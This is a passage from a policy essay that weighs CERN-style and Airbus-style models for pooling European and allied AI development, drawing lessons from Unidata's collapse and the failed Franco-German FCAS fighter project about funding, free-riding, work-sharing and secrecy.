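The seven founders do not include Spain, which hosts one of Europe's largest public supercomputers. Britain, Switzerland and Canada are also missing, although the Centre had recommended including them for their researchers, money and infrastructure. Their absence matters because Britain has Google DeepMind's headquarters and Canada has some of the best-known university groups in the field. All three countries are outside the EU, so including them would make the project more like CERN, which has never limited membership to EU states.

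The founders plan to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal body that at least three EU states can form with the Commission's approval. This is quicker than a treaty, which every member's parliament would normally have to ratify. According to the Élysée's launch announcement, the Commission will fast-track the approval, so the consortium did not yet exist when the founders announced the laboratory. A future government could also abandon an EDIC more easily than a seventy-year-old treaty organisation like CERN.

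#### The money

The €800 million from private partners in the launch announcement is probably part of the €1 billion for the first phase rather than an addition to it. At least €200 million would then have to come from elsewhere, most likely from public budgets.

The public computing time must be separate, because at Leicht's price for chips it is worth far more than the remaining €200 million. The total is about €440 million a year, a third of CERN's budget.

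Both large contributions are less certain than they look. According to DYD's *AMD w projekcie EFAI z udziałem Polski* (2026), AMD, one of the founding partners, describes the private share as a combination of budget and technology contributions. Some of it may therefore arrive as chips or services, which the partners can value at list price, rather than as money for salaries. Paperjam's *IA* reports that the seven states have yet to settle how much each will contribute to the public share. CERN's members set their contributions with a formula, and the new laboratory may need something similar.

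Companies have pledged most of the new laboratory's budget, excluding computing time, whereas member governments fund almost all of CERN. The announcement names AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl. AMD sells chips to Europe's public supercomputers, including the LUMI AI Factory, and would benefit from research that made its products easier to use in place of Nvidia's. Europe would benefit too, but AMD is American and subject to the same export controls as Nvidia.

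#### The research

According to Bertuzzi, the laboratory's research priorities in February included reinforcement learning, AI agents, AI for robots and other machines, and world models, which learn to predict how actions will change their surroundings. The laboratory would work on problems that are not yet ready for a commercial product and help its researchers start companies when they are. The founders do not promise a European rival to ChatGPT. The laboratory already has an advisory committee, whose members include Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

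Telecompaper nevertheless describes it as a joint laboratory for frontier AI models that will reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. The two descriptions imply different tests of success. A research laboratory succeeds if it publishes important ideas and trains good people, even if American companies are the first to turn those ideas into products, whereas a supplier succeeds only if European users can switch to its models.

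According to the Centre, only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models from 2027. The laboratory has more than a billion euros, but the money has to last five years.

Germany is also paying for the same kind of research through SPRIND's contest, in which each of the ten teams starts with €3 million, according to Cyber Valley's *Call for applications*. The best teams would get more in later rounds, possibly as much as €1 billion each. A contest spreads the risk that any one idea is wrong and can stop funding teams that fail, but a permanent laboratory is better at keeping experienced people together for a decade. Because so little is known about what will replace today's models, there is a reasonable case for funding both, though each would get less money.

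A third effort began at the same Paris gathering, where eight large European companies promised to work together on AI projects, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. This industrial plan is separate from the laboratory.

### How far the comparison holds

CERN's founders were also trying to catch up with the United States. In November 1959, only five years after the treaty took effect, CERN's Proton Synchrotron became the most powerful accelerator in the world. An American machine overtook it the next year, but Europe was no longer far behind.

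CERN's founders had help that an AI laboratory is unlikely to get. In 1952 some of CERN's designers visited Brookhaven, an American government laboratory where physicists had just found a way to focus a particle beam much more tightly. The Americans explained the method, and CERN redesigned its machine around it. Brookhaven could share it freely because it had no product to protect. Today's leading AI developers publish much less about how they train their best models, so a new laboratory would have to rediscover their methods or hire people who know them.

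#### Commercial and military value

A better AI model has commercial value as soon as it works, and it can have immediate military uses. States that share one therefore have reasons to disagree about who may use it, who may sell it and who may see how it works. They also have domestic companies to consider: France might hesitate to contribute its best ideas to a laboratory whose discoveries a German competitor of Mistral could use.

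Defenders of the CERN model reply that the laboratory can stop before research becomes a product. The European Frontier AI Initiative planned to hand its projects over to new companies once "private capital can take over". This division makes sense for research that takes ten years to become useful. But a new AI training method can go from a paper to a commercial model within months, so there may be little time before an important discovery becomes commercially valuable.

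The Centre's other answer is to keep sensitive work in-house behind strong security, because the laboratory would be an attractive target for spies. That protects military uses better, but it gives up the openness that made CERN easy to share. The new laboratory has chosen open science instead, which will make it easier for its members to agree but give them no exclusive use of its discoveries.

Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web at CERN to help physicists share information, and in 1993 CERN let anyone use the software for free. American companies built most of the large businesses that followed. Europeans still gained enormously from the web, and it might never have spread if CERN had charged for it. An open AI laboratory could likewise be well worth its cost without making Europe any less dependent on foreign suppliers.

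#### Ageing equipment

The Proton Synchrotron, now 67 years old, still supplies protons to the Large Hadron Collider, which sits in a tunnel that CERN dug for an earlier machine. Because such equipment stays useful for decades, members can spread the payments over many years, and a two-year delay is annoying but rarely ruins a project.

AI chips lose their value much faster. If the world's computing capacity keeps doubling every nine months, a cluster that never grows will have about a hundredth of its original share after five years. The share provided by a fixed allowance of GPU-hours falls more slowly, because public centres install newer chips that do more computing per hour, but those chips are not a hundred times as fast. The new laboratory's members have in effect agreed on a budget that will provide a smaller share of the world's computing capacity every year.

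Supporters can fairly answer that the laboratory will use public supercomputers, which other programmes replace regularly, instead of owning a machine, so it avoids the worst risk of buying chips that soon become obsolete. But it then depends on the gigafactories opening on time and on their owners reserving capacity for it. Compute also requires continual spending. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, considerably more than the Large Hadron Collider cost to build.

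#### Salaries

A physicist who wants to study the Higgs boson has nowhere better to work than CERN, because no company is building a larger collider. CERN can therefore recruit the best people in the field on an international civil servant's salary, and universities pay the other researchers who work on its experiments. An AI researcher, however, can earn several times that salary in California and have more chips to work with.

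Leicht's budget allows more than $3 million a year for each ordinary member of the technical staff. If the new laboratory paid that much, its entire €200 million a year would cover only about 70 people, so it will have to hire people who accept less.

Some researchers will accept lower pay to join a public laboratory. The Centre argues that scientific freedom can attract them, and that a non-profit can protect them from the commercial pressure to "release or perish". It cites Britain's AI Safety Institute as an example of how a government can set up a technical body quickly. The institute hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on public salaries. But it mainly tests other developers' models, which takes fewer people and far less compute than training them. Researchers may also be more willing to take a pay cut for a government AI safety role than to build the same kind of product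 as their old employer with worse equipment.

#### Where sharing is easiest

Safety research is the kind of pooled AI research that most resembles particle physics. A method for detecting deception in AI models is useful to every state and keeps most of its value when others copy it, but companies may have too little interest in it to develop it alone. Universities could do much of the work on open-weight models, which are months rather than years behind the newest ones. The obstacle is that companies own the newest models and decide who may examine them.

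Applied research is another candidate. In *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (October 2026), Glauner, Ommer and three colleagues, including CLAIRE co-founder Hoos, assessed a German government deal with Nvidia that would bring more chips to the country. They considered the deal sensible but no substitute for sovereignty in hardware and software, and thought Europe's best chance of catching up lay in specific uses of AI. A shared laboratory could provide data and tests for these uses that no single university can afford, though companies in the same industry would have to agree to contribute what they know.

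## Pooling industry: the Airbus model

Some advocates of joint AI development would rather copy Airbus than CERN. CERN gives its discoveries away, whereas Airbus sells aircraft in competition with the American company Boeing. Airbus grew out of a 1967 agreement between governments, and in 2003 it delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time. A similar European alliance in computers, an industry closer to AI, lasted only two years.

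### How Airbus was built

In the 1960s American companies made most of the world's airliners. European companies designed good aircraft, but each sold too few to cover the cost of developing them. In September 1967 Britain, France and West Germany agreed to work together on the A300, a 300-seat airliner. Britain and France were each to pay 37.5% of the development cost and West Germany 25%. The governments would go ahead only if their national airlines ordered 75 aircraft, and the airlines didn't want that many.

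The engineers saved the project by making the aircraft smaller. Their new design of December 1968 had about 250 seats and no longer needed a new engine from Rolls-Royce. That engine had been one of Britain's main reasons for taking part, and the British government also doubted that the aircraft would sell. Britain withdrew in April 1969, but Hawker Siddeley, the British company designing the wings, stayed on as a subcontractor, partly with West German money.

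France and West Germany signed a new agreement in May 1969. In December 1970 their aircraft makers founded Airbus Industrie, each holding half, and Spain's CASA joined a year later with 4.2%. Airbus was a small organisation that coordinated the design and sold the aircraft, while the partners owned the factories. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the work came to be divided, with France doing the avionics and final assembly, Germany the fuselage, Britain the wings and Spain the tail. Converted Boeing aircraft carried the finished sections to Toulouse.

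Governments paid for development through launch aid. Each lent money to its own company, which repaid the loan through a levy on every aircraft sold. If too few aircraft sold to repay the loan, the government bore the loss.

The A300 entered service in 1974 and sold poorly at first. Most of the early orders came from Air France and Lufthansa, and in 1976 Airbus sold almost nothing, leaving finished aircraft in Toulouse without buyers. It broke into the American market the next year by lending four A300s to Eastern Air Lines for six months for free. Eastern liked them and ordered 23. Britain rejoined in 1979, when the state-owned British Aerospace took a 20% share, about half of what Britain had given up ten years earlier.

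For thirty years, the partners were both Airbus's owners and its suppliers, so each wanted a high price for its own parts and kept its real costs from the others. In 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged, and in 2001 they and the British partner turned Airbus into a single company that controlled its own factories. National divisions remained after the merger. In 2006 Airbus announced long delays to the A380, its largest airliner, partly because engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse had used incompatible versions of the same design software, so the wiring didn't fit.

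### Why Airbus succeeded

Airliner designs change slowly. The basic layout, with swept wings and engines hung beneath them, was settled before the A300 existed, and Airbus kept building A300s until 2007. A late entrant could study what worked, and a design that sold badly for a few years could still sell well later.

Slow change also made temporary subsidies effective. In aircraft factories, the labour needed for each aircraft typically falls by about a fifth every time total output doubles. The labour for the nth aircraft is then roughly

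labour for the first × n^(−0.32)

so the hundredth takes less than a quarter as much work as the first. A newcomer therefore loses money on its early aircraft however good they are, and the incumbent can undercut it. Launch aid kept Airbus going until it had built enough aircraft to compete on cost.

Airbus had an obvious opponent in Boeing and found a gap in the market. No American company made a twin-engine wide-body aircraft, and fuel economy mattered much more after oil prices rose in 1973. Airlines also wanted a second supplier, because a single one could charge what it liked. Their need grew as Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997.

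European governments were also patient, waiting more than thirty years for Airbus to overtake Boeing, through changes of government and long trade disputes with the United States. World Trade Organization judges eventually found that some of the aid to Airbus broke trade rules, as did some American aid to Boeing.

Airbus did not try to make everything in Europe. The first A300s had engines designed by the American company General Electric. This left the United States with some control over Airbus's exports, but it also gave General Electric a reason to want Airbus to succeed. Nvidia would have a similar interest in a European AI developer that bought its chips.

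### The failure in computing

Like several of today's AI programmes, France's attempt to build a computer industry began with an American refusal. In the mid-1960s the United States blocked France's atomic energy commission from buying a Control Data 6600, then the world's fastest computer, because the commission wanted it for work on the hydrogen bomb. General Electric had also taken control of Machines Bull, the leading French computer maker, in 1964.

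De Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a national computer industry. It merged several small companies into one, CII, subsidised it and steered public bodies towards buying its computers. It also founded a research institute, now called Inria, which is still one of Europe's leading centres for computer science. CII was less successful. It built one of its first large computers to an American design under licence, and it never sold enough outside the French public sector to cover its costs.

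In July 1973 CII formed Unidata with Siemens of West Germany and Philips of the Netherlands. They planned a common range of computers to compete with IBM, the American company that held more than half of the European market. Their plan resembled the Airbus model, with each partner developing some of the machines and all three combining their sales networks.

The partners distrusted one another from the start. Siemens was much bigger than CII, and many people in France expected it to take over. The electrical company CGE, one of CII's main shareholders, competed with Siemens in other markets and opposed the alliance. CII was losing money, and France's new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, was less attached to de Gaulle's industrial projects. In May 1975 the French government announced that CII would merge with Honeywell-Bull, the former Machines Bull, now largely owned by the American company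 Honeywell. The French side would hold a majority, and the state promised subsidies and public orders. Siemens and Philips had not agreed to the merger, and Unidata broke up by the end of the year. Within a few years Siemens was selling large computers made by Fujitsu of Japan.

France had more to lose by leaving Airbus than by leaving Unidata, so loyalty to its partners was not the only reason it stayed. In 1976 it backed a plan for Dassault, a French company, to develop an airliner with McDonnell Douglas, but the plan came to nothing. The A300 was already flying by then, and leaving Airbus would have meant abandoning a finished aircraft and the factories that made it. Unidata had only begun to sell its common range when France left.

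The two industries also differed in how easily customers could buy from a new supplier. An airline could fly A300s alongside its Boeings once it had trained crews for them. A company with an IBM computer had years of software that ran only on IBM's system, and would have to rewrite much of that software to use another maker's machine. IBM also brought out new generations quickly. It announced the System/360 in 1964 and replaced it with the System/370 in 1970, so a rival that took six years to match one generation would then face the next. Unidata needed decades of patience as much as Airbus did, but the machines it was trying to match would keep changing during that time.

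### The "Airbus for AI" proposals

Tan and colleagues propose a "Public AI Company" that would combine the national efforts of states such as Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Britain. Each state would choose an organisation to take part, which could be a national champion such as Mistral or a public laboratory such as Spain's supercomputing centre. The organisations would share the expensive early work, above all pretraining, and offer customers one common service. Each would then adapt the shared model to its own languages and laws and run it in local data centres. Tan and colleagues compare these organisations to flag-carrying airlines, since a Spanish or Japanese AI company would own and operate its version of the jointly built model.

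The paper attributes past failures to structure as well as money. Public laboratories lack product developers and risk capital, so few people use their models. The paper describes a consortium like OpenEuroLLM as having twenty research agendas and no product. A national champion can find customers, but a foreign company may buy it. For example, the American chipmaker AMD bought Finland's Silo AI in 2024, after Silo had trained models on a publicly funded supercomputer.

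In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan propose a public-private laboratory to pretrain a family of open base models that anyone may use. They say participating laboratories and companies could then move up to 70% of their pretraining money to post-training, distribution and specific uses.

A little arithmetic shows what this implies. Suppose n members have equal pretraining budgets, and the shared model costs c times as much as one member would have spent alone. The share of its budget that each member saves is

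s = 1 − c / n

Tan and colleagues advise starting with four laboratories. For four members to save 70%, the shared model can cost only 1.2 times as much as each member's own. With ten members, it could cost three times as much for the same saving. The more members spend on a bigger shared model, the less they save by pooling.

Even if members pooled everything they would have spent on training separate models, they might not have enough for a frontier model. Mistral's pretraining of Large 4 took nearly six million GPU-hours, worth about $16 million at the price in Anton Leicht's budget for a frontier project. If ten members each contributed that much, they would have $160 million, about a seventh of what the 2025 blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues projected for one leading training run in 2026. Pooling would avoid wasting chips on ten similar models. But Taylor and Tan say middle powers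 must close the gap with the frontier, and these savings would not be enough to do that.

The proposal's first steps are much smaller. Tan and colleagues think ten people could produce a first version in three months with about 100,000 GPU-hours, which they price at $150,000. That is about a sixtieth of the computing time Mistral used, but enough to adapt an existing model and find out whether two laboratories can work together. Tan and colleagues would build demand for existing open models before training a large one. This work has begun with Apertus, the Swiss model. Taylor and Tan describe a coalition that runs it for users worldwide on donated computers in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia, with Amazon as one of the hosts.

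The paper acknowledges the political risks, citing Gaia-X, a European cloud project that suffered from infighting, and the bankrupt Swedish battery maker Northvolt. It therefore recommends that no country have a permanent quota of the work, and that the company have clear milestones and a plan for closing down if it misses them. Airbus had such quotas for decades. Its partners might never have joined without a promised share of the work, but the promise made Airbus slower and more expensive.

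Later events have weakened one of the paper's economic arguments. The paper argued in August 2025 that there was an opening because investment in frontier training had begun to taper and most private companies were giving up pretraining. The leading American companies have since raised their spending plans sharply, and Mistral has trained a trillion-weight model from scratch.

#### Leicht's version

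Leicht uses Airbus as a model for ownership rather than for dividing work. Governments would carry the early risk of a $500 billion project and own the resulting company. If it succeeded, they could sell part of it to European investors and recover some of their money. A state that left early would lose its stake, which would give members a reason to stay.

Airbus was financed differently, through launch aid that governments recoup from sales of one product over many years. A levy on each use of an AI model would have only months to recover the model's cost before a better one replaced it. Equity suits AI better because the company can outlast any one model, but it is also riskier, since the shares may be worth nothing if the project never reaches the frontier.

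Leicht would also run the project as one company from the start. A few founders would make the technical decisions, and each government would appoint a senior "project czar" to deal with the founders. The project would buy the best teams from companies like Mistral and Cohere but not keep those companies intact, because leading researchers would not join what they saw as a continuation of failed efforts. Tan and colleagues would keep the companies as members.

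Airbus's history partly supports both approaches. It began as a group of national companies because no government in 1970 would have given up its aircraft maker, and it became one company because the group worked badly. An AI coalition that followed the same path could not wait thirty years to become one company, so it might have to ask governments at the outset for a concession that Airbus's members made only after the business was established.

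### Industrial pooling in 2026

#### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

The closest thing today to a cross-border Airbus company is a merger between two start-ups, Cohere of Toronto and Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg. According to *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, 2026), they announced a partnership in April 2026, and the German retailer Schwarz Group, already an important shareholder in Aleph Alpha, promised $600 million.

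Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed a merger agreement on 16 September. The combined company will keep the Cohere name, have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research centre in Heidelberg, and employ more than 1,000 people. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the deal still needed regulatory approval and that the companies expected to complete it before the end of the year. The companies call it a merger, but a source told the same outlet that Cohere, the larger company, is buying Aleph Alpha.

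The two businesses fit together fairly well. Cohere sells language models and a workplace assistant to large companies, while Aleph Alpha makes small models for companies and public agencies and helps them use the models, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026). Unlike CII and Siemens, they don't have to settle who builds which part of a common product. The choice of managers also reflects a bargain, with Aleph Alpha's people set to serve as chief operating officer and chief research officer under Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez.

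Governments have followed the companies. On 29 October Cohere announced the first part of a funding round of up to C$7 billion ($5 billion), which would value it at C$35.7 billion. Canada will invest up to $1.14 billion (Dina, 2026, *‘Frontier fatalism’*), or C$1.6 billion (Potter, 2026, *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*). If Canada invests the maximum and Cohere raises the full C$7 billion, the state will own about 4.5%, so its influence comes mostly from the conditions attached. Cohere plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and to spend about $1.2 billion on computing infrastructure there by 2030.

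Schwarz Group leads the round, and Dina does not name the German government among the investors. Cohere (2026) promises investment in both countries and "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". Those safeguards will matter if the two governments disagree, for example over which country gets the next data centre.

Samuel Weinbach, the future chief research officer, said in Montreal that the combined company could be a true rival to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the figures make that hard to believe for now. Cohere's revenue in 2025 was $240 million, about what Anthropic took in every day and a half in the third quarter of 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, because Cohere says its recurring revenue has since grown by more than 165% in a year. But at Leicht's price for chips, $1.2 billion would buy only 12,000 to 13,000, about three times as many as Mistral used to train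 Large 4. The merger may well produce a stronger supplier for banks and ministries, but not a frontier developer.

#### The 19-state industrial project

In September 2026, 19 EU states launched a joint project on industrial AI with more than €10 billion to spend, according to *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026). It is an Important Project of Common European Interest, or IPCEI. EU law normally limits subsidies so that rich states can't outbid poor ones for factories and jobs, but an IPCEI lets several states subsidise a shared goal if the Commission approves the aid.

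Croatia's Ministry of Justice, Public Administration and Digital Transformation says the goal is to train specialised models for industry on the large amounts of data that European companies already hold. Germany coordinates the project. As with Japan's Noetra, the participants' main advantage is data that American developers would struggle to collect.

The project has developed slowly. RVO's *Value Chain Description* (2025), a Dutch planning document, first appeared in July 2025. A year later, Austria's research funding agency, FFG (2026), still described the project as being in its design phase, with 17 states taking part.

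An IPCEI resembles launch aid in one respect, since each government normally pays the companies in its own country. But at Airbus, all the parts had to fit into a single aircraft. Participants in the IPCEI will work on many separate applications, and nothing obliges a Finnish machine maker to use a model developed by an Italian one. Split equally, €10 billion would give each state about €530 million, which could pay for some very useful industrial models but isn't one large fund for a single developer.

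#### The eight-company pledge

On 2 December eight large European companies promised to work together on AI: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris tech creators summit* (2026) puts the possible gain at up to €150 billion a year, which would be somewhat less than 1% of the EU's economic output. Hürriyet Daily News attributes this figure to the French presidency, which expects the gain between 2030 and 2035. The presidency is promoting the projects and so has reason to be optimistic, and the gain depends on how widely other companies adopt the results.

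The eight are not founding a company together. Smaller groups of them have agreed on particular projects:

- Mistral and ASML will develop computing capacity in Europe.
- ASML, Airbus, BMW and Siemens will create large chip design centres.
- BMW, Mistral and Siemens will develop models for designing and testing vehicles.
- Airbus and Mistral will use AI to work on aircraft with lower emissions.

Mistral is in three of these, so the pledge could give it steady industrial customers, as Air France and Lufthansa were for the early Airbus. BMW and Siemens also know what they need from a vehicle model, while public research consortia often have to guess what users need. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total, or roughly €100 million each.

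Siemens, once a partner in Unidata, has committed to much less in the new arrangement. If one project fails or a partner leaves, the others can continue, but the companies have given up the economies of scale of building one product together.

### How a model differs from an aircraft

Tan and colleagues acknowledge several differences between aerospace in the 1960s and AI now. Including Unidata in the comparison shows that AI resembles the computer industry in some of the most important ways.

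| | A300 | Unidata's computers | Shared AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the market | More than 30 years | Several years | Months |
| Cost of one more copy | Tens of millions of dollars | The price of building a machine | Almost nothing |
| Changing supplier | Retrain crews, wait for delivery | Rewrite software | Often possible in a day |
| Main rivals | Boeing and two other American makers | IBM | Several American and Chinese developers |
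| Likely first customers | National airlines | Public bodies | Public bodies and industrial partners |

Patience would help an AI coalition much less than it helped Airbus, because models go out of date quickly. The A300s that stood unsold in 1976 were still good aircraft when buyers appeared, but a model that went unused for eighteen months would be worse than ones anybody could download for free. A coalition could still be patient with a team, which keeps its skills from one model to the next, but it would have to pay for a new model every few months while it waited for users.

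AI developers also lack the aircraft maker's learning curve. Each A300 cost less to build than the one before, so early sales helped make later ones profitable. Serving a model to more customers brings in money and some useful data, but the next frontier model usually costs more to train than the last. Subsidies would have to grow until the developer had enough revenue to replace them.

Because copying a model costs little, each member of a coalition can have the whole model, and members need not argue about where to assemble it, as Airbus's partners did. But if the weights are open, states that paid nothing can have it too. A foreign airline that wanted an A300 had to buy one, and the levy on that sale went towards repaying European taxpayers. With an open model, the coalition could charge only for running it, and would compete with every cloud company that had downloaded the same weights.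 Tan and colleagues recognise that open models still leave much of the market power with large cloud companies, and say the Public AI Company would need a business model that open source does not supply. Members would get some advantages, such as a say in which languages the model learns well, but a finance ministry might prefer to wait and download the model for free.

Developing a model is also harder to divide among countries than building an aircraft. A wing built in Britain fits a fuselage built in Germany because the engineers agree beforehand on how the parts will join. A training run adjusts all of a model's weights together, so countries cannot build separate parts and assemble them later. States could still divide the stages, with one preparing data, another testing the model and others adapting it, as Tan and colleagues suggest. But one team would have to control the training run,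 and the country that hosted it would gain the most valuable experience.

A company can often send its requests to a new model without rewriting its software, which removes the obstacle that hurt IBM's competitors most. That makes it easier to win customers from OpenAI, but just as easy to lose them. Switching is harder once a company has built its work around one developer's agents, so a newcomer would do better to win customers before that happens.

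AI customers also want another supplier for a different reason than airlines did. Airlines needed Airbus because they had few other choices. AI customers already have three leading American developers and several good Chinese ones, so price competition does not depend on a European or Canadian entrant. But they lack a strong supplier outside the United States and China. Since June 2026, many customers have said they want one, but they will have to accept a weaker or more expensive model, at least at first.

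Governments could supply the early demand, as state-owned airlines did for the A300. Leicht expects them to be the first customers and thinks they might also have to push private companies towards the joint model, which would do harm if the model were worse than what those companies could buy elsewhere. Air France could fill an A300 with passengers who didn't care who had built it, but an engineer at BMW would quickly notice if a compulsory model wrote worse code.

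## Why aligned states find it hard to pool resources

On 8 June 2026, after almost nine years of trying, France and Germany announced that they would not build a fighter aircraft together. The aircraft was the core of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) and would have replaced the French Rafale and the Eurofighter from about 2040. The two states are close allies, and they started the project because neither wanted to pay for such a programme alone. Four days after the announcement, the United States cut off foreign users of Anthropic's two newest models. A joint AI developer would require similar states to share money, jobs, secrets and control, and to agree much faster.

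### National champions

President Macron and Chancellor Merkel launched the FCAS fighter jet project in 2017, and Spain joined two years later. *Why the Franco-German FCAS fighter jet project failed* (Müller and Issel, 2026) puts its latest estimated cost at €80–100 billion. Dassault, the French maker of the Rafale, led work on the aircraft, while Airbus, representing Germany and Spain, led work on the drones that would fly with it. Dassault wanted control of the fighter because it could build one "from A to Z", but Airbus would not accept a subordinate role. The companies also fought over patents, sensitive data and future revenue.

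Fiott (2026), a policy brief from a Brussels research centre, reports a French fear that Germany and Airbus had joined the project to learn how to build fighters on their own. Germany and Airbus complained that Dassault wanted German money without giving Germany any control or part in developing the technology.

The French and German governments could not make the companies working on their joint fighter agree. Macron had little influence over Dassault, according to RUSI's *FCAS* (2026). Chancellor Friedrich Merz governs with the CSU, a Bavarian party, and most of Germany's combat aircraft industry is in Bavaria. Müller and Issel quote the French presidency as saying that Germany thought it "not possible to put further pressure on the companies". Dassault will now develop a French fighter alone. Airbus, Thales and Indra will continue work on the "combat cloud", a network linking aircraft,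 drones and other weapons, according to Großwald's *Germany and France Abandon the Joint FCAS Fighter After Eight Years*.

In a joint AI project, Mistral could easily end up in Dassault's position. If Mistral led the work, German and Canadian taxpayers would be strengthening a French company. If it did not, it would be teaching its competitors, including the merged Cohere and Aleph Alpha, skills it had spent years developing.

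Fiott recommends that joint projects focus on technology that no participant has already mastered. By this standard, AI is a better candidate than fighter jets, since no company in a middle power has reached the frontier. Early-stage research at the joint European laboratory also meets the standard, at least until a discovery becomes valuable.

### Fair return and the choice of sites

Under the rule of fair return, each state gets back in contracts roughly what it pays into a joint programme. This makes the spending easier to defend at home, but managers have to choose suppliers by nationality as well as by price and quality. The Eurofighter, which Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain built jointly, has a final assembly line in each country.

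New members make it harder to agree on how to divide a joint project. Germany is looking for another fighter project, and one candidate is the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) of Britain, Italy and Japan. In November 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Italy's defence minister opposed admitting Germany as an equal and had suggested making it an observer, with no part in designing the aircraft. Italy and Japan reportedly feared delay and a smaller share of the work for their own companies (Linnemann, 2026, *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*). The Italian defence ministry called the story "entirely misleading". It said observer status would speed up Germany's route to full membership (D'Urso, 2026, *Italy Backs Germany's GCAP Full Membership Ambitions*). Linnemann is not sure the denial is credible, because Italy and Japan had both reacted coolly when the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, publicly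 courted Germany.

EU states already compete over where to put AI data centres, whose AI champion will lead, who will pay and who will get the jobs, according to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a report by the American think tank Brookings. A frontier project would have less work to hand out than a fighter programme, because much of Leicht's $500 billion would go to Nvidia for chips and the project would employ only about 3,150 people. A state that paid in $50 billion could not expect to get that much back in contracts, so the members would compete even harder for the data centres and the headquarters.

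Choosing a data centre's location through political bargaining could be expensive. If bargaining put one of the project's five or six gigawatts in a country where permits take a year longer, the loss would be about $5 billion, based on the Carnegie Endowment's US figure of $500 million per 100 megawatts.

Leicht would accept some dispersal, with offices in several cities, partly to suit the researchers, and a few data centres in countries that insisted on having one. Abecassis and colleagues propose fewer core facilities than member states, so that leading researchers work in the same place. States could contribute money, chips, data or people and get licensing rights in proportion. Concentrating the work this way is probably better for the research, but a finance minister may struggle to persuade parliament to pay billions for a licence when the facility is abroad.

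### Free-riding

If the project publishes its model's weights, states that paid nothing get the model too. Suppose, as an invented example, that every €1 billion spent on an open model is worth €300 million to each of ten states. Together they gain €3 billion, so the spending is worthwhile for the group, but a state that pays the €1 billion itself gets only €300 million back. Each state would therefore do better to let the others pay, and if all ten reason this way, the model gets no funding.

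The joint European laboratory faces a mild free-rider problem. It plans to practise open science, so the twenty EU states that did not join can read its results for free, as can OpenAI. The seven founders decided to pay anyway, perhaps because companies promised most of the first €1 billion and the members will have the jobs and the trained people. Free-riders would be much harder to ignore if each of the seven had to find $70 billion for a project on the scale of Leicht's.

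The usual remedy for free-riding is to exclude those who don't contribute. Brookings proposes "contribution-for-access", under which states and companies receive rights to shared infrastructure and intellectual property in return for money, technology, energy, data or purchases. Leicht would also let outside states buy guaranteed access one level below that of full members, without a full vote. Abecassis and colleagues leave the choice to the founders but assume for illustration that the model will be licensed.

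A closed model is harder to promote as a public good. Universities could not examine it freely, and start-ups would depend on a licence from a government-backed monopoly. Abecassis and colleagues hope to attract researchers who dislike the secrecy of American companies, but those researchers may not want to work on another secret model. Preventing people from using the model is also wasteful, because another copy costs almost nothing.

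The members could compromise by keeping each new model to themselves for several months before publishing it, so that non-payers always get it later. But the best Chinese open-weight model was only 93 days behind the leaders in early December, so a head start of three or four months would be worth paying for only if the joint model were close to the frontier.

### Command in a crisis

A dispute over a launch veto helped to end NATO's plan for a shared nuclear fleet. AI partners would avoid that dispute because each member could hold its own copy of the weights, but they could still disagree about computing capacity. During a war or a large cyberattack, every member would want to run many more copies of the model at once, and only some would have the data centres to do it. A host government might put its own users first, or even order the developer to stop serving another member, as Washington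 ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreigners.

Members may also want different things from the model. Merz said in February 2026 that France needed a fighter able to carry nuclear weapons and operate from an aircraft carrier, and that Germany currently did not, although the partners had earlier agreed on common requirements. Airbus's chief executive suggested building two versions, which seems to have made the dispute worse. Two versions of an AI model would cost far less than two versions of a fighter. France could train its copy for offensive cyber operations without Germany doing the same. They would still have to decide how much to train the shared base model on attacking computers, and what to do if one member's version leaked.

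Fiott advises settling what a system is for, and when states will use it, before companies start designing it. For an AI project, this would mean a treaty that gives every member a copy of the current weights on its own soil and guarantees it a share of the common computing capacity in an emergency. The governments' "project czars" in Leicht's plan could warn of a dispute early, but their job is to explain the governments and the developers to each other. Somebody else would have to decide who gets the chips.

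Abecassis and colleagues see an advantage in divided control. A single state can easily withhold a model for its own benefit, but several states with different interests would struggle to agree to do so. The same division could be dangerous if the members had to act quickly, for example to withdraw a version with a serious flaw.

### Sharing secrets

Giving each member state a copy of the model protects the members from one another, but it also gives spies more places to steal it from. The training methods are at least as sensitive as the weights. Abecassis and colleagues point out that AI developers protect these methods mainly as trade secrets, because patents would require publishing them. Unlike a patented invention, which its owner can show to a partner and still charge for, a trade secret loses its value once enough people know it, and a partner that leaves the project will still know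 it.

Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, was reluctant to share sensitive data and patents with Airbus on the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), according to German television reporting cited by Müller and Issel. He had good reason to be cautious, since Airbus is now looking for other partners to build a fighter with.

An AI project would depend on knowledge leaking from other companies, but it would also lose some of its own knowledge this way. Leicht describes its planned recruitment from the leading American companies as "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage". American companies are increasingly keeping their research teams apart, so each recruit may soon know less. The project's own researchers could also take its methods to better-paid jobs in California.

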